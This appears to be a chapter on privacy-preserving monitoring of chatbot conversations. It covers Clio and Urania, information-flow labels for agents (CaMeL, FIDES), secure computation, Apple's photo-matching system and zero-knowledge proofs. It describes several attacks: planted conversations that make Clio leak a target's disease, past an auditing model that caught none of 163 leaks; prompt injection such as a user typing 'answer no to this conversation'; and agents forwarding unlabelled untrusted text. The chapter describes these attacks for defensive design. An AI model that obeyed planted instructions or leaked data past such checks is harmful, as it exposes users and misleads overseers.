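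In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study about 250,000 conversations each. The rules resembled a set of caps. Each group had a fixed list of questions, each study drew a fresh random sample, and the researchers could not run queries themselves. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before releasing it. The company says it would reconsider its privacy analysis if it ran several studies on one sample, and it is right to, because the answers would then together reveal more about the same people.

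This secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. As Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains, a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody can read them to check. Anthropic gave the Oxford team none of the results for one question because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading clusters.

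A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released data and failed. It linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. But the team worked from published results, and Anthropic's threat model did not cover outsiders who plant their own conversations to make the system leak someone else's.

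In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested that kind of attack on a local copy of Clio. They mixed artificial medical conversations into 1,000 real ones from a public dataset and assumed that the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. When the copy ran on Qwen models, the attacker could confidently name the target's disease in 65% of cases, and those answers were almost always right. With Claude models, which Clio's instructions were written for, the attacker could do so in 17% of cases, and every answer was correct. That share fell to 2% among 100,000 conversations, even though the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one. In a separate test, the auditing model caught none of 163 successful leaks and gave more than half of them its best privacy score.

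Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. Attackers would not know the sampling period or the research question, and their conversations would have to be picked in random sampling and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Clio's privacy then depends mainly on the difficulty of planting enough conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design. Anthropic is probably right about most outsiders today, but attacks can become easier, and even a 2% success rate would expose some people.

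### Urania and the price of a guarantee

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, built at Google with differential privacy from start to finish. The system places the centres of the clusters with a noisy algorithm, adds noise to the cluster sizes and drops clusters whose noisy sizes are too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the description. Since that model never sees a conversation, it cannot leak more than the keywords already do, whatever it writes.

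The budget is the sum of the ε values for the centres, the sizes and the keyword counts. The weakest setting in the main tests used 10 + 1 + 5 = 16, and the strictest used 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, with a further 1 for choosing the keyword list. Under the stricter setting, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the share of topics that Urania captured fell from 72% to 8%. In one example, a user had asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, and the description was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". This is a serious weakness for a monitor looking for rare dangers, because the noise tends to hide small clusters.

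Liu and colleagues also tested whether someone could tell from the output that a sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simplified Clio. It was too weak to distinguish the two designs clearly. Annamalai and colleagues ran a harder test using planted conversations. Against a worst-case version of Urania with ε = 25, the attacker's confident answers were right in 15% to 51% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50 the range was 58% to 100%, so readers need to know ε to judge how much protection a "differentially private" system gives.

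Google has since used Urania in its own research. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) applies it to requests for images and claims that the summaries will not contain sensitive data even if the keywords do. This claim is too strong, because differential privacy limits the probability of a leak but does not rule one out.

Urania's guarantee also covers one conversation at a time. For someone with 20 conversations in the data, ε = 4 weakens to ε = 80, which protects almost nothing about what those conversations have in common, such as an illness. The guarantee also covers only the published summaries, so it does not restrain the system's operator, who holds the conversations.

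*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Google design that addresses both weaknesses. It combines noisy totals with secure enclaves, which are meant to keep the raw data from the operator too. In a 2026 talk, *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use*, Rakshita Tandon of Google reported a privacy guarantee of ε = 1 per user for the step that discovers categories. The system processes up to about 100,000 inputs per batch, so the nerve-agent monitor would need a hundred batches a day. It uses a small language model, and Tandon named speed and memory as the main obstacles to using larger models.

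## Information-flow control: labels that limit where data may go

A cap on reports limits how many the two officials receive, but not what they do with a report after opening it. Ordinary access control has the same gap, because it controls who may open a file but usually doesn't stop them from pasting the contents into an e-mail. Information-flow control attaches a label to the data, copies the label onto everything computed from that data, and checks it before anything leaves the system. If a report's label names only the two officials as readers, the system will block any attempt to send the report, or a summary of it, to an immigration office.

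The copy problem remains after a report leaves the system. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a label system for AI agents, does not claim to control what a recipient does after delivery.

### How labels combine

Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave the idea its mathematical form. Every item belongs to a security class, and information may flow from one class to another only if a fixed relation allows it. One of her examples is a system with medical, financial and criminal records. A result computed from a medical and a financial record belongs to the class {medical, financial} and may flow only to places cleared for both. The three kinds of record give 2³ = 8 classes, from the empty set, which may flow anywhere, to the full set, which may flow only to places cleared for all three.

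These classes form a lattice, so any two of them have a single least restrictive class that respects the limits of both, which Denning calls their join. The join lets a machine label a result without interpreting its content. If every step obeys the relation, so does any sequence of steps.

Information can also flow without anyone copying it. For example, a program might set a flag to 0 and then change it to 1 if a conversation asks for help with a nerve agent. Anyone who sees the flag learns something about the conversation, even if the flag stays at 0, so the flag must carry the conversation's label. Denning calls this an implicit flow. She set aside covert channels, such as a program's effect on the machine's load, which labels do not track.

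The strictest standard is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. According to SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, one domain does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other later sees. For the nerve-agent monitor, this would mean that the officials' screens look the same whatever people type into the chatbot. Such a monitor would be useless, so every practical monitor has to break noninterference somewhere, and its designer must decide where. Lowering a label with authorisation is called declassification.

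*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) divides the authority to declassify data among the data's owners. Each label lists the owners and the readers each owner accepts. Only a reader accepted by every owner may see the data, and an owner can loosen only their own part of the label. In the paper's example of a medical study, researchers run patient data through another firm's statistics package, which contains a confidential database. The package can read the patient data but cannot pass it on, because it does not own that data. The researchers cannot read the result until the package removes its restriction. The study needs four declassifications before the public can see the findings.

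### Labels for the nerve-agent monitor

In the nerve-agent example, let the users own their conversations and the authority own the monitor's instruction.

| Item | Readers the users accept | Readers the authority accepts | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | User, monitor | No restriction | User, monitor |
| Monitor's instruction | No restriction | Monitor, officials, inspectorate | Monitor, officials, inspectorate |
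| Working notes, flag and draft report | User, monitor | Monitor, officials, inspectorate | Monitor |
| Report after declassification | User, monitor, officials | Monitor, officials, inspectorate | Monitor, officials |

The monitor computes its notes, its flag and its draft report from both the conversation and the instruction, so all three carry both owners' restrictions. Only the monitor appears on both lists. The draft report cannot reach the officials until someone adds them to the users' list, which requires declassification.

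The users cannot approve each report themselves, especially the user it concerns. Myers and Liskov solve a similar problem in a bank with a small program that both the bank and its customers trust. The program may release the amount of each transaction so that the bank can update its total assets. The monitor could have a similar release program, which would add the officials to the users' list only if the flag is "yes", the report uses the fixed form, fewer than 200 reports have gone out that day and the twelve months have not run out.

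The inspectorate could then concentrate on this program and the machinery that tracks the labels, instead of studying everything else that handles the text. But if the authority can rewrite the release program, the users' part of the label does not protect anyone. The release program also has to accept the monitor's "yes" without being able to check that it is correct.

### CaMeL and FIDES

The recent interest in labels comes mostly from a different problem, prompt injection, in which an AI agent reading e-mails or web pages follows instructions that an attacker planted there. The nerve-agent monitor is vulnerable because it reads text that the watched parties write. A user could type "answer no to this conversation", or try to make the monitor report someone else. Labels can record how far to trust data as well as who may read it, and anything computed partly from untrusted data counts as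 untrusted.

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses two language models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted data and extracts what the plan needs, but it cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool use, it checks those tags against a policy and allows or denies the action. In the nerve-agent monitor, a planted instruction could still produce a wrong flag, but it could not add a step that e-mails the conversation to a stranger.

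*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that is less rigid than CaMeL. FIDES lets the planner work step by step and replaces untrusted results with variable names, so the planner can pass an e-mail along without reading it. Unlike CaMeL's planner, it can also inspect an untrusted result if it needs to, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks many later actions.

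Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and a set of planted attacks. With the GPT-4o model and no attacks under way, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| Area | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
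| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, so hiding the data did not stop every attack. With checks, none succeeded against either agent, after the team discounted cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly. The policy was meant to block some of the lost tasks, such as paying a bill according to instructions in an untrusted file. Others failed because GPT-4o mixed up the variable names, and OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, did better.

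The perfect security score is partly due to the set-up, in which Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. Outside a benchmark, nobody knows in advance which fields attackers will use, and the guarantee doesn't hold if a label is wrong.

CaMeL also reduces how many tasks agents complete. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five models on multi-step professional tasks. One of the researchers had also worked on CaMeL. The share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers had switched off the policies on data flows, so these figures show the effect of planning without seeing the data and exclude any further loss from labels blocking data.

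They also found that protecting each agent separately does not fully protect a group of agents. In their tests on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had put untrusted text into its request to another without the text's label, so the second agent treated the whole request as trusted. Sending the data separately, with its label, stopped these attacks too. A monitor made up of several models, each reporting suspected problems to the next, would need the same precaution.

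### Counting the approvals

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like these make labels look worse than they are. In practice, many companies have a person approve an agent's consequential actions, while the benchmark lets the unprotected agent act freely. The paper therefore counts the tasks that an agent can finish without any approval. With the o3-mini model, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks this way, FIDES 50.1%, and PRUDENTIA, the paper's own successor to FIDES, 59.1%. PRUDENTIA tells the planner what the labels and policies are so that it can avoid plans that would be blocked. It can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of untrusted data once, so that a to-do list with ten actions needs one approval instead of ten.

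This is a fair correction for office agents, but it helps a monitor less. PRUDENTIA has no general step for declassifying secrets, because Kolluri and colleagues think the right decision depends too much on the situation. Instead, it requires a person to approve the individual action. A person approving the release of a report about a private conversation would normally have to read the report first, which already discloses private information to that person.

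CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA also trust the user who gives the orders and protect that user from outsiders' data. In a monitoring system, the principal gives the orders, and the watched parties need protection from the principal too. The divided ownership that Myers and Liskov proposed suits monitoring better, provided that the principal cannot act in the watched parties' name.

### When everything carries the label

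A language model can draw on everything in its context for each word it writes, and nobody can reliably trace which parts of the context a given word depended on. FIDES therefore gives a model's output the join of the labels of all its inputs. If the nerve-agent monitor read 1,000 conversations in one session and then wrote "nothing to report", that sentence would carry the restrictions of every user involved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, in which every item ends up with every label and tracking them becomes pointless. Either almost nothing can leave, or declassification alone determines what does.

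A fresh session for each conversation at least keeps the users' labels apart. Costa and colleagues also mention a method that finds which inputs influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, which can give it a less restrictive label. This helps only when a secret document was in the context but did not influence the answer, so it can't make the label on a flag less restrictive, because a flag has to depend on the secret text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes, as a direction for research, labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each source.

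Using separate models for trusted and untrusted data keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context, but the quarantined model's output still carries the label of the data it read. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the quarantine by letting that model use the tools its label permits. This makes the agent more capable, but its output is just as restricted.

Restricting output types is the most promising response for a monitor. FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to pick one item from a fixed list, and it adds the answer's type to the label. A policy can then release a yes or no while holding back free text computed from the same conversation. This still declassifies some information, but little enough that the release can be judged.

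However, such a label does not record how many answers a result draws on. Joining two identical labels gives the same label, so a result computed from 24 yes-or-no answers can still carry the type "yes or no" or "fixed list", although the answers together could single out one conversation in 10 million. The system needs a separate counter, which the FIDES paper says its design could accommodate as a rule about the history of actions. The paper's AgentDojo tests also left out restricted outputs and hid data only if it was untrusted, not if it was confidential. They therefore provide little evidence of how well FIDES would keep a monitor's secrets.

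FIDES also enforces a weaker property than noninterference, which Costa and colleagues judged too restrictive. This property, explicit secrecy, stops secret data from flowing directly into a public place, but an observer may still infer secrets from the order in which the agent uses its tools. For example, if the monitor opened a special form only when the flag was "yes", anyone who saw the form open would know the flag's value.

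Several newer designs do not let a model authorise a release on its own. *SafeFlow* (2026) requires several conditions to hold before a sensitive action, and treats a model's explanation only as evidence, not as permission. *Agent libOS* lets a model's judgement stop an action or escalate it, but not approve it. The nerve-agent monitor cannot fully follow this rule because its model's "yes" triggers the report, but ordinary code can still determine the recipient, form and number of reports.

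### Purpose, time and role

Real mandates rarely fit a fixed list of readers because they set conditions on role, time and purpose. For example, a mandate may let the officials on duty see a report for 90 days, and only for weapons investigations. *Agent libOS* cites a classification of declassification rules by what someone may release, who may release it, where and when. Adding conditions on role, time and purpose makes such rules flexible enough to express something like contextual integrity.

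More flexible rules are harder to check. With four kinds of data and five possible recipients, an inspector has 20 combinations to check. If the answer also depends on three purposes, on whether a case is open and on which of twelve months it is, there are 1,440. Myers and Liskov wanted a computer to check most flows before the program runs, partly because refusing a flow during the run can itself reveal something about the data. But a rule that depends on who is on duty has to be checked during the run, and that check depends on an accurate clock and staff list.

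The language used to write the plans also matters. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of Python, even in restricted form, because features such as types that change during a run make a plan difficult to analyse in advance. It recommends a simpler language with bounded loops and simple conditions. Denning had reasoned similarly. No procedure can always determine whether a right will leak in a general model of access rights, so she looked for restrictions that would make the question easy to answer. In a later article, *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, Myers and Liskov still conceded that information-flow control "has been difficult to put into practice".

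Purpose is the hardest condition to enforce, because a computer can check a stated purpose but not a motive. A designer has to replace "only for weapons investigations" with conditions the computer can check, such as an open case number, a named recipient and a short list of permitted actions. An official who wants to read a former partner's flagged conversation can still enter the number of a genuine case and pass every label check. To catch this, someone has to compare the request with the case file and check whether the conversation is relevant.

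## Computing on data that stays encrypted

Labels work only if the software checks them, and whoever controls the machine can switch the checks off and read the conversations. The users of the nerve-agent monitor therefore still have to trust the cloud company. Cryptographers have found several ways for one party to compute on data it cannot read, which removes much of the need for that trust.

### Adding three secret numbers

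Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Suppose three cloud companies, A, B and C, made 12, 30 and 5 nerve-agent reports last month. They want to know the total, but none wants to reveal its own number. They agree to keep only the remainder after dividing by 100, so that 105 counts as 5. Each company then splits its number into three shares, picking two at random and choosing the third so that all three add up to its number. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other companies.

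| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number, 12 | 47 | 81 | 84 | 212, which counts as 12 |
| B's number, 30 | 65 | 20 | 45 | 130, which counts as 30 |
| C's number, 5 | 9 | 33 | 63 | 105, which counts as 5 |
| Subtotal each company announces | 21 | 34 | 92 | 147, which counts as 47 |

The subtotals give 47, the true total. B holds only one share of A's number, 81, which is equally likely whatever A's number is.

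As with Anna and Ben's average salary, the total still reveals something. If B and C share their numbers, they can subtract them from the total to get A's exact number. C could also enter a false number, and nobody would notice that the total was wrong.

Multiplication takes more work. To multiply two numbers, each split into three shares, the companies need nine smaller products. Each company can compute one of these alone, but the other six combine shares held by different companies, so the companies have to exchange further messages. The method works for any function because any computer program can be broken down into additions and multiplications. However, even a simple comparison such as "is this number above 30?" takes many multiplications.

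The watched parties can leave the computing to others. For example, users' devices could split each conversation into shares and send them to servers run by the cloud company, the inspectorate and a university. The users would then have to trust these three not to pool their shares. Some protocols keep the inputs secret even if all participants but one collude. Faster ones require an honest majority, and the fastest also assume that everybody follows the protocol.

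### Homomorphic encryption, set intersection and functional encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on encrypted data and get an encrypted answer that only the holder of the private key can read. The toy version of RSA with public key 33 and 3 can do this for multiplication. It encrypts 2 as 8 and 4 as 31. Someone who knows neither original number can compute 8 × 31 = 248 and divide by 33, which leaves a remainder of 17. The key holder decrypts 17 and gets 8, the product of 2 and 4. In 2009 Craig Gentry constructed the first scheme that allows any number of both additions and multiplications, and therefore any function. Such schemes hide each number using a small random error. The errors grow with every step, so the computer has to keep refreshing the encrypted numbers, which is slow.

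Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. For example, a browser can check whether a password is on a list of stolen ones without revealing the password to the list's owner. If the lists contain phone numbers, however, an authority that entered every number in the country would learn the other party's entire list.

In functional encryption, an issuer hands out keys that each reveal one function of the encrypted data. Suppose an encrypted record contains the number of times three suspicious words occur in an e-mail, and the counts are 2, 0 and 5. A key for the weights 3, 1 and 4 gives its holder the score 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 4 × 5 = 26, but not the separate counts. Three keys with different weights are usually enough to work out all three, so the issuer has to keep track of how many keys it hands out, much as a query budget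 limits questions. Schemes for weighted sums are practical, but schemes for arbitrary programs are not.

| Method | Who learns the answer | Whom the data's owners must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | The parties that the protocol names | Enough participants not to pool their shares |
| Homomorphic encryption | The holder of the private key | The key holder not to obtain the encrypted inputs, which the same key opens |
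| Private set intersection | One or both of the list owners | The other list owner to submit an honest list |
| Functional encryption | Anyone with a key for that function | The issuer not to hand out broader keys, and key holders not to pool theirs |

All four methods hide the inputs, but they compute whatever function the parties agreed on, from whatever inputs the parties supply. Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk, in *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, note that proving a multi-party protocol secure neither ensures that its inputs suit the purpose nor prevents the parties from computing something that reveals too much. As an extreme example, the three cloud companies could agree on a function that outputs all three of their numbers, and a protocol for that function could still meet the formal definition of security.

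### How Apple's system would have worked

In August 2021 Apple announced a system for finding known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people upload to iCloud. Other companies commonly scan uploaded photos on their own servers, where they can view all of them. Apple wanted to find the illegal photos without being able to view the rest, so it used a form of private set intersection.

The phone reduces each photo to a NeuralHash, Apple's version of a perceptual hash, and then compares it with a list that the phone's owner must not be able to read. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apple disguises the list. The server turns each listed hash x into a point H(x) on an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. It multiplies H(x) by a secret number α to get P = α·H(x). Nobody knows a practical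 way to recover α from such a product. The server puts the values of P into a table and fills the empty slots with random points. Every phone receives the same table with its operating system. Apple also publishes L = α·G, where G is a fixed public point.

For each photo, the phone creates an encrypted "safety voucher". It finds the slot in the table where the photo's hash y would be if it were on the list, and takes the point P from that slot. It then picks two random numbers, β and γ, and computes

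Q = β·H(y) + γ·G and S = β·P + γ·L.

The phone locks the voucher with a key made from S, but sends only Q with it. Apple's server multiplies Q by its secret α and gets β·α·H(y) + γ·α·G. This equals S only if P = α·H(y), which means that the photo's hash is on the list. (The real design tries two slots for each photo.)

Suppose the values are ordinary numbers, with G = 1 and α = 7, so L = 7. A listed picture has H(x) = 10, so P = 70. With β = 3 and γ = 5, a copy of that picture gives Q = 35 and S = 245. The server computes 7 × 35 = 245 and can open the voucher. A different photo with H(y) = 11 gives Q = 38, so the server computes 7 × 38 = 266, which is the wrong key. The real system needs the curve because, with ordinary numbers, anyone could find α by dividing L by G.

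The phone's owner cannot tell whether a photo matched. Otherwise, as Bhowmick and colleagues explain, people could discover what was on the list by adding test pictures.

*A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System* (Pinkas, 2021) describes a second layer of encryption that still hides the photo after Apple opens a voucher. This inner layer protects a small copy of the photo with a key that the phone uses for the whole account. Each voucher also contains one share of the key, and under Shamir's secret-sharing scheme the server can rebuild the key only when it has enough shares. Apple (2021) expected to set the threshold at 30 matching images. Once an account exceeded it, the server could open the small copies of the matching photos and check them with a second, independent image hash. Human reviewers would then look at these copies and, if they confirmed the finding, disable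 the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

Phones would also send some fake matches, so that Apple could not count an account's real matches below the threshold.

### What stayed hidden

The cryptography guaranteed that Apple could not read any voucher until the account exceeded the threshold, and could never read vouchers for non-matching photos. This guarantee depends on standard assumptions about elliptic curves and encryption, and on the phone running the software Apple described. Pinkas, an outside cryptographer whose review Apple published, adds that the threshold part would withstand even an attacker with unlimited computing power.

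Apple claimed slightly more than this in its security review, which says that below the threshold its servers "learn nothing about any of the user's photos". Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) similarly says that the protocol reveals the matches only above the threshold. But according to Bhowmick and colleagues, even below the threshold the server sees which vouchers appear to match, although it cannot tell real matches from fake ones. If five vouchers appeared to match, Apple would know that the account had at most five real matches.

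Canetti and colleagues later found another possible leak. Convergent encryption gives identical files identical encrypted forms, so if Apple stored the photos that way, it could identify people who had fewer illegal images than the threshold. The proofs did not rule this out because they covered the vouchers, not how the photos were stored.

Apple also said the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. In its tests, NeuralHash produced three false matches in 100 million ordinary photos and none in about 500,000 pornographic ones. To be cautious, Apple assumed a rate of one in a million and a photo library larger than any that existed. At that rate, if errors are independent across photos, an account would need about six million photos before its chance of being wrongly flagged reached one in a trillion.

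People often take many nearly identical photos, though, so the errors are not fully independent. Someone with 40 shots of the same scene could exceed the threshold at once if NeuralHash confused that scene with a listed image. The figure also covers only accidental matches. Attackers can alter harmless images to produce a match under a learned hash such as NeuralHash, and Apple relied on the second hash and the reviewers to catch these altered images.

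### Who decides what is on the list

The mathematics works equally well for any list of pictures because, as Educated Guesswork points out, the system treats the entries simply as images. Apple acknowledged that someone might add other material to the list by mistake or under coercion, and proposed several safeguards. It would use only hashes submitted by at least two child-safety organisations in countries with different governments. It would publish a hash of the whole encrypted database, which users could compare with the one on their phones, and let auditors check on its premises how it had built the database. Apple also promised to refuse any government's request to add other images or to have its reviewers report them.

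A government would therefore have had to corrupt two organisations and Apple's reviewers, which is a serious obstacle. But users could check only the published hash, and a match would show only that they had the same database as everyone else.

Canetti and Kaptchuk, in *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System*, object that a user's phone cannot verify anything about the images on the list. They also point out that the random points in the table's empty slots look exactly like disguised hashes, so Apple could have hidden extra targets there that even NCMEC could not have detected. Bhowmick and colleagues also mention this possibility and say that Apple addresses it with measures outside the cryptographic protocol, but Canetti and Kaptchuk call those measures "a pinky swear".

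They wanted Apple to prove that its table contained exactly NCMEC's list, without revealing the list. Phones could then refuse to take part if the proof failed. They thought this was technically feasible, but it would not prove that NCMEC's list was right, because nobody can define images of child abuse precisely enough for an algorithm. As a partial substitute, NCMEC could prove that a classifier for sexually explicit images would flag every picture on the list. That would make it hard to add a photograph of a protest, but not legal pornography. Another substitute is a chain of digital signatures from the police, courts and companies that had handled each image.

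Canetti and Kaptchuk also concede that no cryptographic improvement could stop governments from demanding that Apple search for other kinds of content. Scheffler and Mayer (2023) report that civil society groups were especially worried about this kind of expansion. An open letter against the system had more than 7,500 signatures by the time Canetti and Kaptchuk wrote. *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection* notes that Apple had postponed the launch by 4 September 2021. Apple abandoned the system in December 2022. Explaining the decision in August 2023, it accepted much of the critics' argument, including that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

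### Letting the public check the list

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents protocols that would let outsiders check parts of a hash-matching system while the list of hashes stays secret. The protocols can be added to existing designs, and the paper describes them as practical and efficient.

The simplest one certifies that outside groups have approved the list. If child-protection organisations in ten countries had each approved the same version, Apple could not quietly replace it with another. Users would still have to trust those organisations' judgement, but they could choose which organisations to believe, and a government would find it harder to pressure all ten.

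Another protocol proves that a particular lawful image is not on the list. A human rights group could submit a well-known photograph of the Tiananmen protests and receive a proof that the system was not searching for it. This helps address the fear of political censorship, but only for pictures that somebody thinks to ask about. A government could search for a leaked document that no outsider had seen, and nobody would know to request the proof.

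The remaining protocol ensures that users eventually find out about false matches. Under Apple's design, reviewers could have opened and dismissed a user's innocent photos without the user ever knowing. Notification comes only after the harm has happened, but it gives such people grounds to complain. If many of them had photos of the same demonstration, they could also discover a target that should not have been there.

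Scheffler and colleagues say that technology alone cannot fully resolve whether people should trust the list and the software. Their protocols provide evidence about who approved the list and about some of what it leaves out, but people still have to decide whether that evidence is enough.

### The cost of running a language model this way

Existing protocols can find the common entries of two lists of a million items each in less than half a second. Neural networks are much harder to run because even a small language model performs billions of multiplications to read a short text. Between these multiplications, it applies other operations, such as exponentials, which homomorphic encryption can only approximate with more multiplications.

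In 2025 Jungho Moon and colleagues reported that their system, THOR, took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to run BERT-base on a single short input under homomorphic encryption. BERT-base is a language model from 2018 with 110 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Without encryption, the model can process such an input in milliseconds on similar hardware, so encryption made it roughly 100,000 times slower. Multi-party computation often needs less arithmetic, but the servers have to exchange data throughout the calculation, sometimes gigabytes for one short text. Better algorithms and specialised chips are reducing these overheads, but they are still very large.

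The nerve-agent monitor cannot run this way at present. At ten minutes each, its 10 million daily conversations would keep about 69,000 graphics processors busy around the clock, running a model far too weak to judge whether a conversation gives "practical help" with a weapon. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model 100 times larger would need nearly seven million processors.

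### What encryption could do for the nerve-agent monitor

Another problem is who should hold the decryption key. If each user encrypted their conversations with their own key, only that user could decrypt the monitor's answer. If the authority held the key, it could also decrypt the conversations once the cloud company gave it the encrypted copies. The key would have to be split among several holders who agree to decrypt only the monitor's answers.

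The chatbot also has to read a conversation to reply. Unless the chatbot runs on encrypted data too, the cloud company already has access to the text, and encrypting the monitor's copy protects users only from the authority. Apple's design avoided this problem because the phone could process a photo before uploading it.

Private set intersection could still handle a narrower task with an acceptable amount of computation. Suppose the authority has a secret list of 50,000 chemical names and code words. The cloud company could find out which conversations contain them without seeing the list, and the authority would not see any conversations. But many chemistry students and historians would use the same words, so the matches would be useful at most for choosing which conversations a better classifier should examine.

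Encrypted computation could even make it easier for the authority to change its target unnoticed. If the authority encrypted its instruction as well, the cloud company's engineers would see only different encrypted numbers after the change.

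## Zero-knowledge proofs that a monitor followed a rule

The authority could publish a commitment to its instruction, but that alone would not show that the monitor used that instruction. A zero-knowledge proof can show this, because it lets a checker verify that a statement about hidden data is true without learning anything else about the data. An inspectorate could use one to confirm that a report follows from the approved instruction without reading the instruction or the conversation.

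### A proof with a coin

Suppose Anna wants to convince Ben that she knows a number whose square leaves remainder 31 when divided by 33. Her secret number is 8, because 8² = 64 = 33 + 31. Ben could find it by trial and error, but if the divisor were a 600-digit number instead of 33, this would be as hard as splitting the divisor into its prime factors.

Anna picks a random number, say 5, and sends Ben its square, 25. Ben tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Anna sends the 5, and Ben checks that 5² = 25. If it lands tails, she sends 5 × 8 = 40, which counts as 7. Ben squares the 7 and gets 49, which counts as 16. He then multiplies the two squares he already has, 25 × 31 = 775, which also counts as 16, so the two results match. They repeat this many times, with a new random number each time.

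Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the checker. Anna can do this because she can answer whichever way the coin lands. Soundness means that a prover with a false claim almost always fails. An impostor can prepare an answer for heads or for tails, but not both, because dividing one answer by the other would reveal the root. The impostor therefore has a one in two chance of passing each round, and about a one in a million chance of passing twenty.

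Zero knowledge means that the checker could have produced everything he sees without the prover's help. Ben could decide on tails in advance, pick 7 as the answer, and work out that Anna would have had to send 25 first. Rounds he invents this way look exactly like real ones, so he learns nothing about the 8 from the real ones. Anna must never reuse a random number, though, because Ben could then receive both the 5 and the 7 and compute her root.

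An inspectorate that checks proofs months later cannot toss coins while the prover works. In a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986, the prover instead derives the tosses from a hash of its own first messages, which produces a single file that anyone can check. A cheating prover can keep trying new random numbers until the tosses let a false proof pass, so the proof needs enough rounds that even an enormous number of attempts is very unlikely to succeed.

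Similar proofs exist for any calculation a computer can perform, and the checker does not have to repeat the calculation. For example, multiplying two tables of 5,000 by 5,000 numbers takes 125 billion multiplications by the usual method. A checker who has both tables and the claimed product can instead multiply the second table by a random column of 5,000 numbers, multiply the first table by the result, and see whether this matches the claimed product multiplied by the same random column. This takes 75 million multiplications, and a wrong product almost never passes. Proof systems for neural networks use more elaborate versions of this idea that can also keep the tables hidden.

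### What the monitor could prove

Suppose the authority publishes commitments to the monitor's model W and its instruction m. Each night, the cloud company publishes one value that commits it to the full list of that day's conversations. With each report, the company could then prove that it knows a W, an m and a conversation x that match these commitments, and that W answers "yes" when given m and x.

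*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure in ZKMLOps, a framework for auditing AI systems. Every proof includes a value that fixes the list of approved inputs and a hash of the model's files, so changing even a single weight invalidates the old proofs.

| Statement | Can a proof establish it? |
|---|---|
| The same model and instruction produced every report | Yes, if all the proofs refer to the same commitments |
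| The inspectorate approved this version | Yes, if the inspectorate matched the commitments to the version it tested |
| The company sent at most 200 reports that day, all on the fixed form | Yes, for reports sent through the official channel |
| The conversations are genuine and none is missing | Only with outside evidence, such as signatures from users' devices |
| The model is good at recognising practical help with nerve agents | No |
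| Nobody ran another model on the same conversations | No |

A proof can be valid even if the classifier is poor, so somebody still has to test what the committed model detects. The company also needs the readable text of a conversation to produce a proof about it, so the proof hides the conversation from the inspectorate but not from the company's staff.

### From image classifiers to large language models

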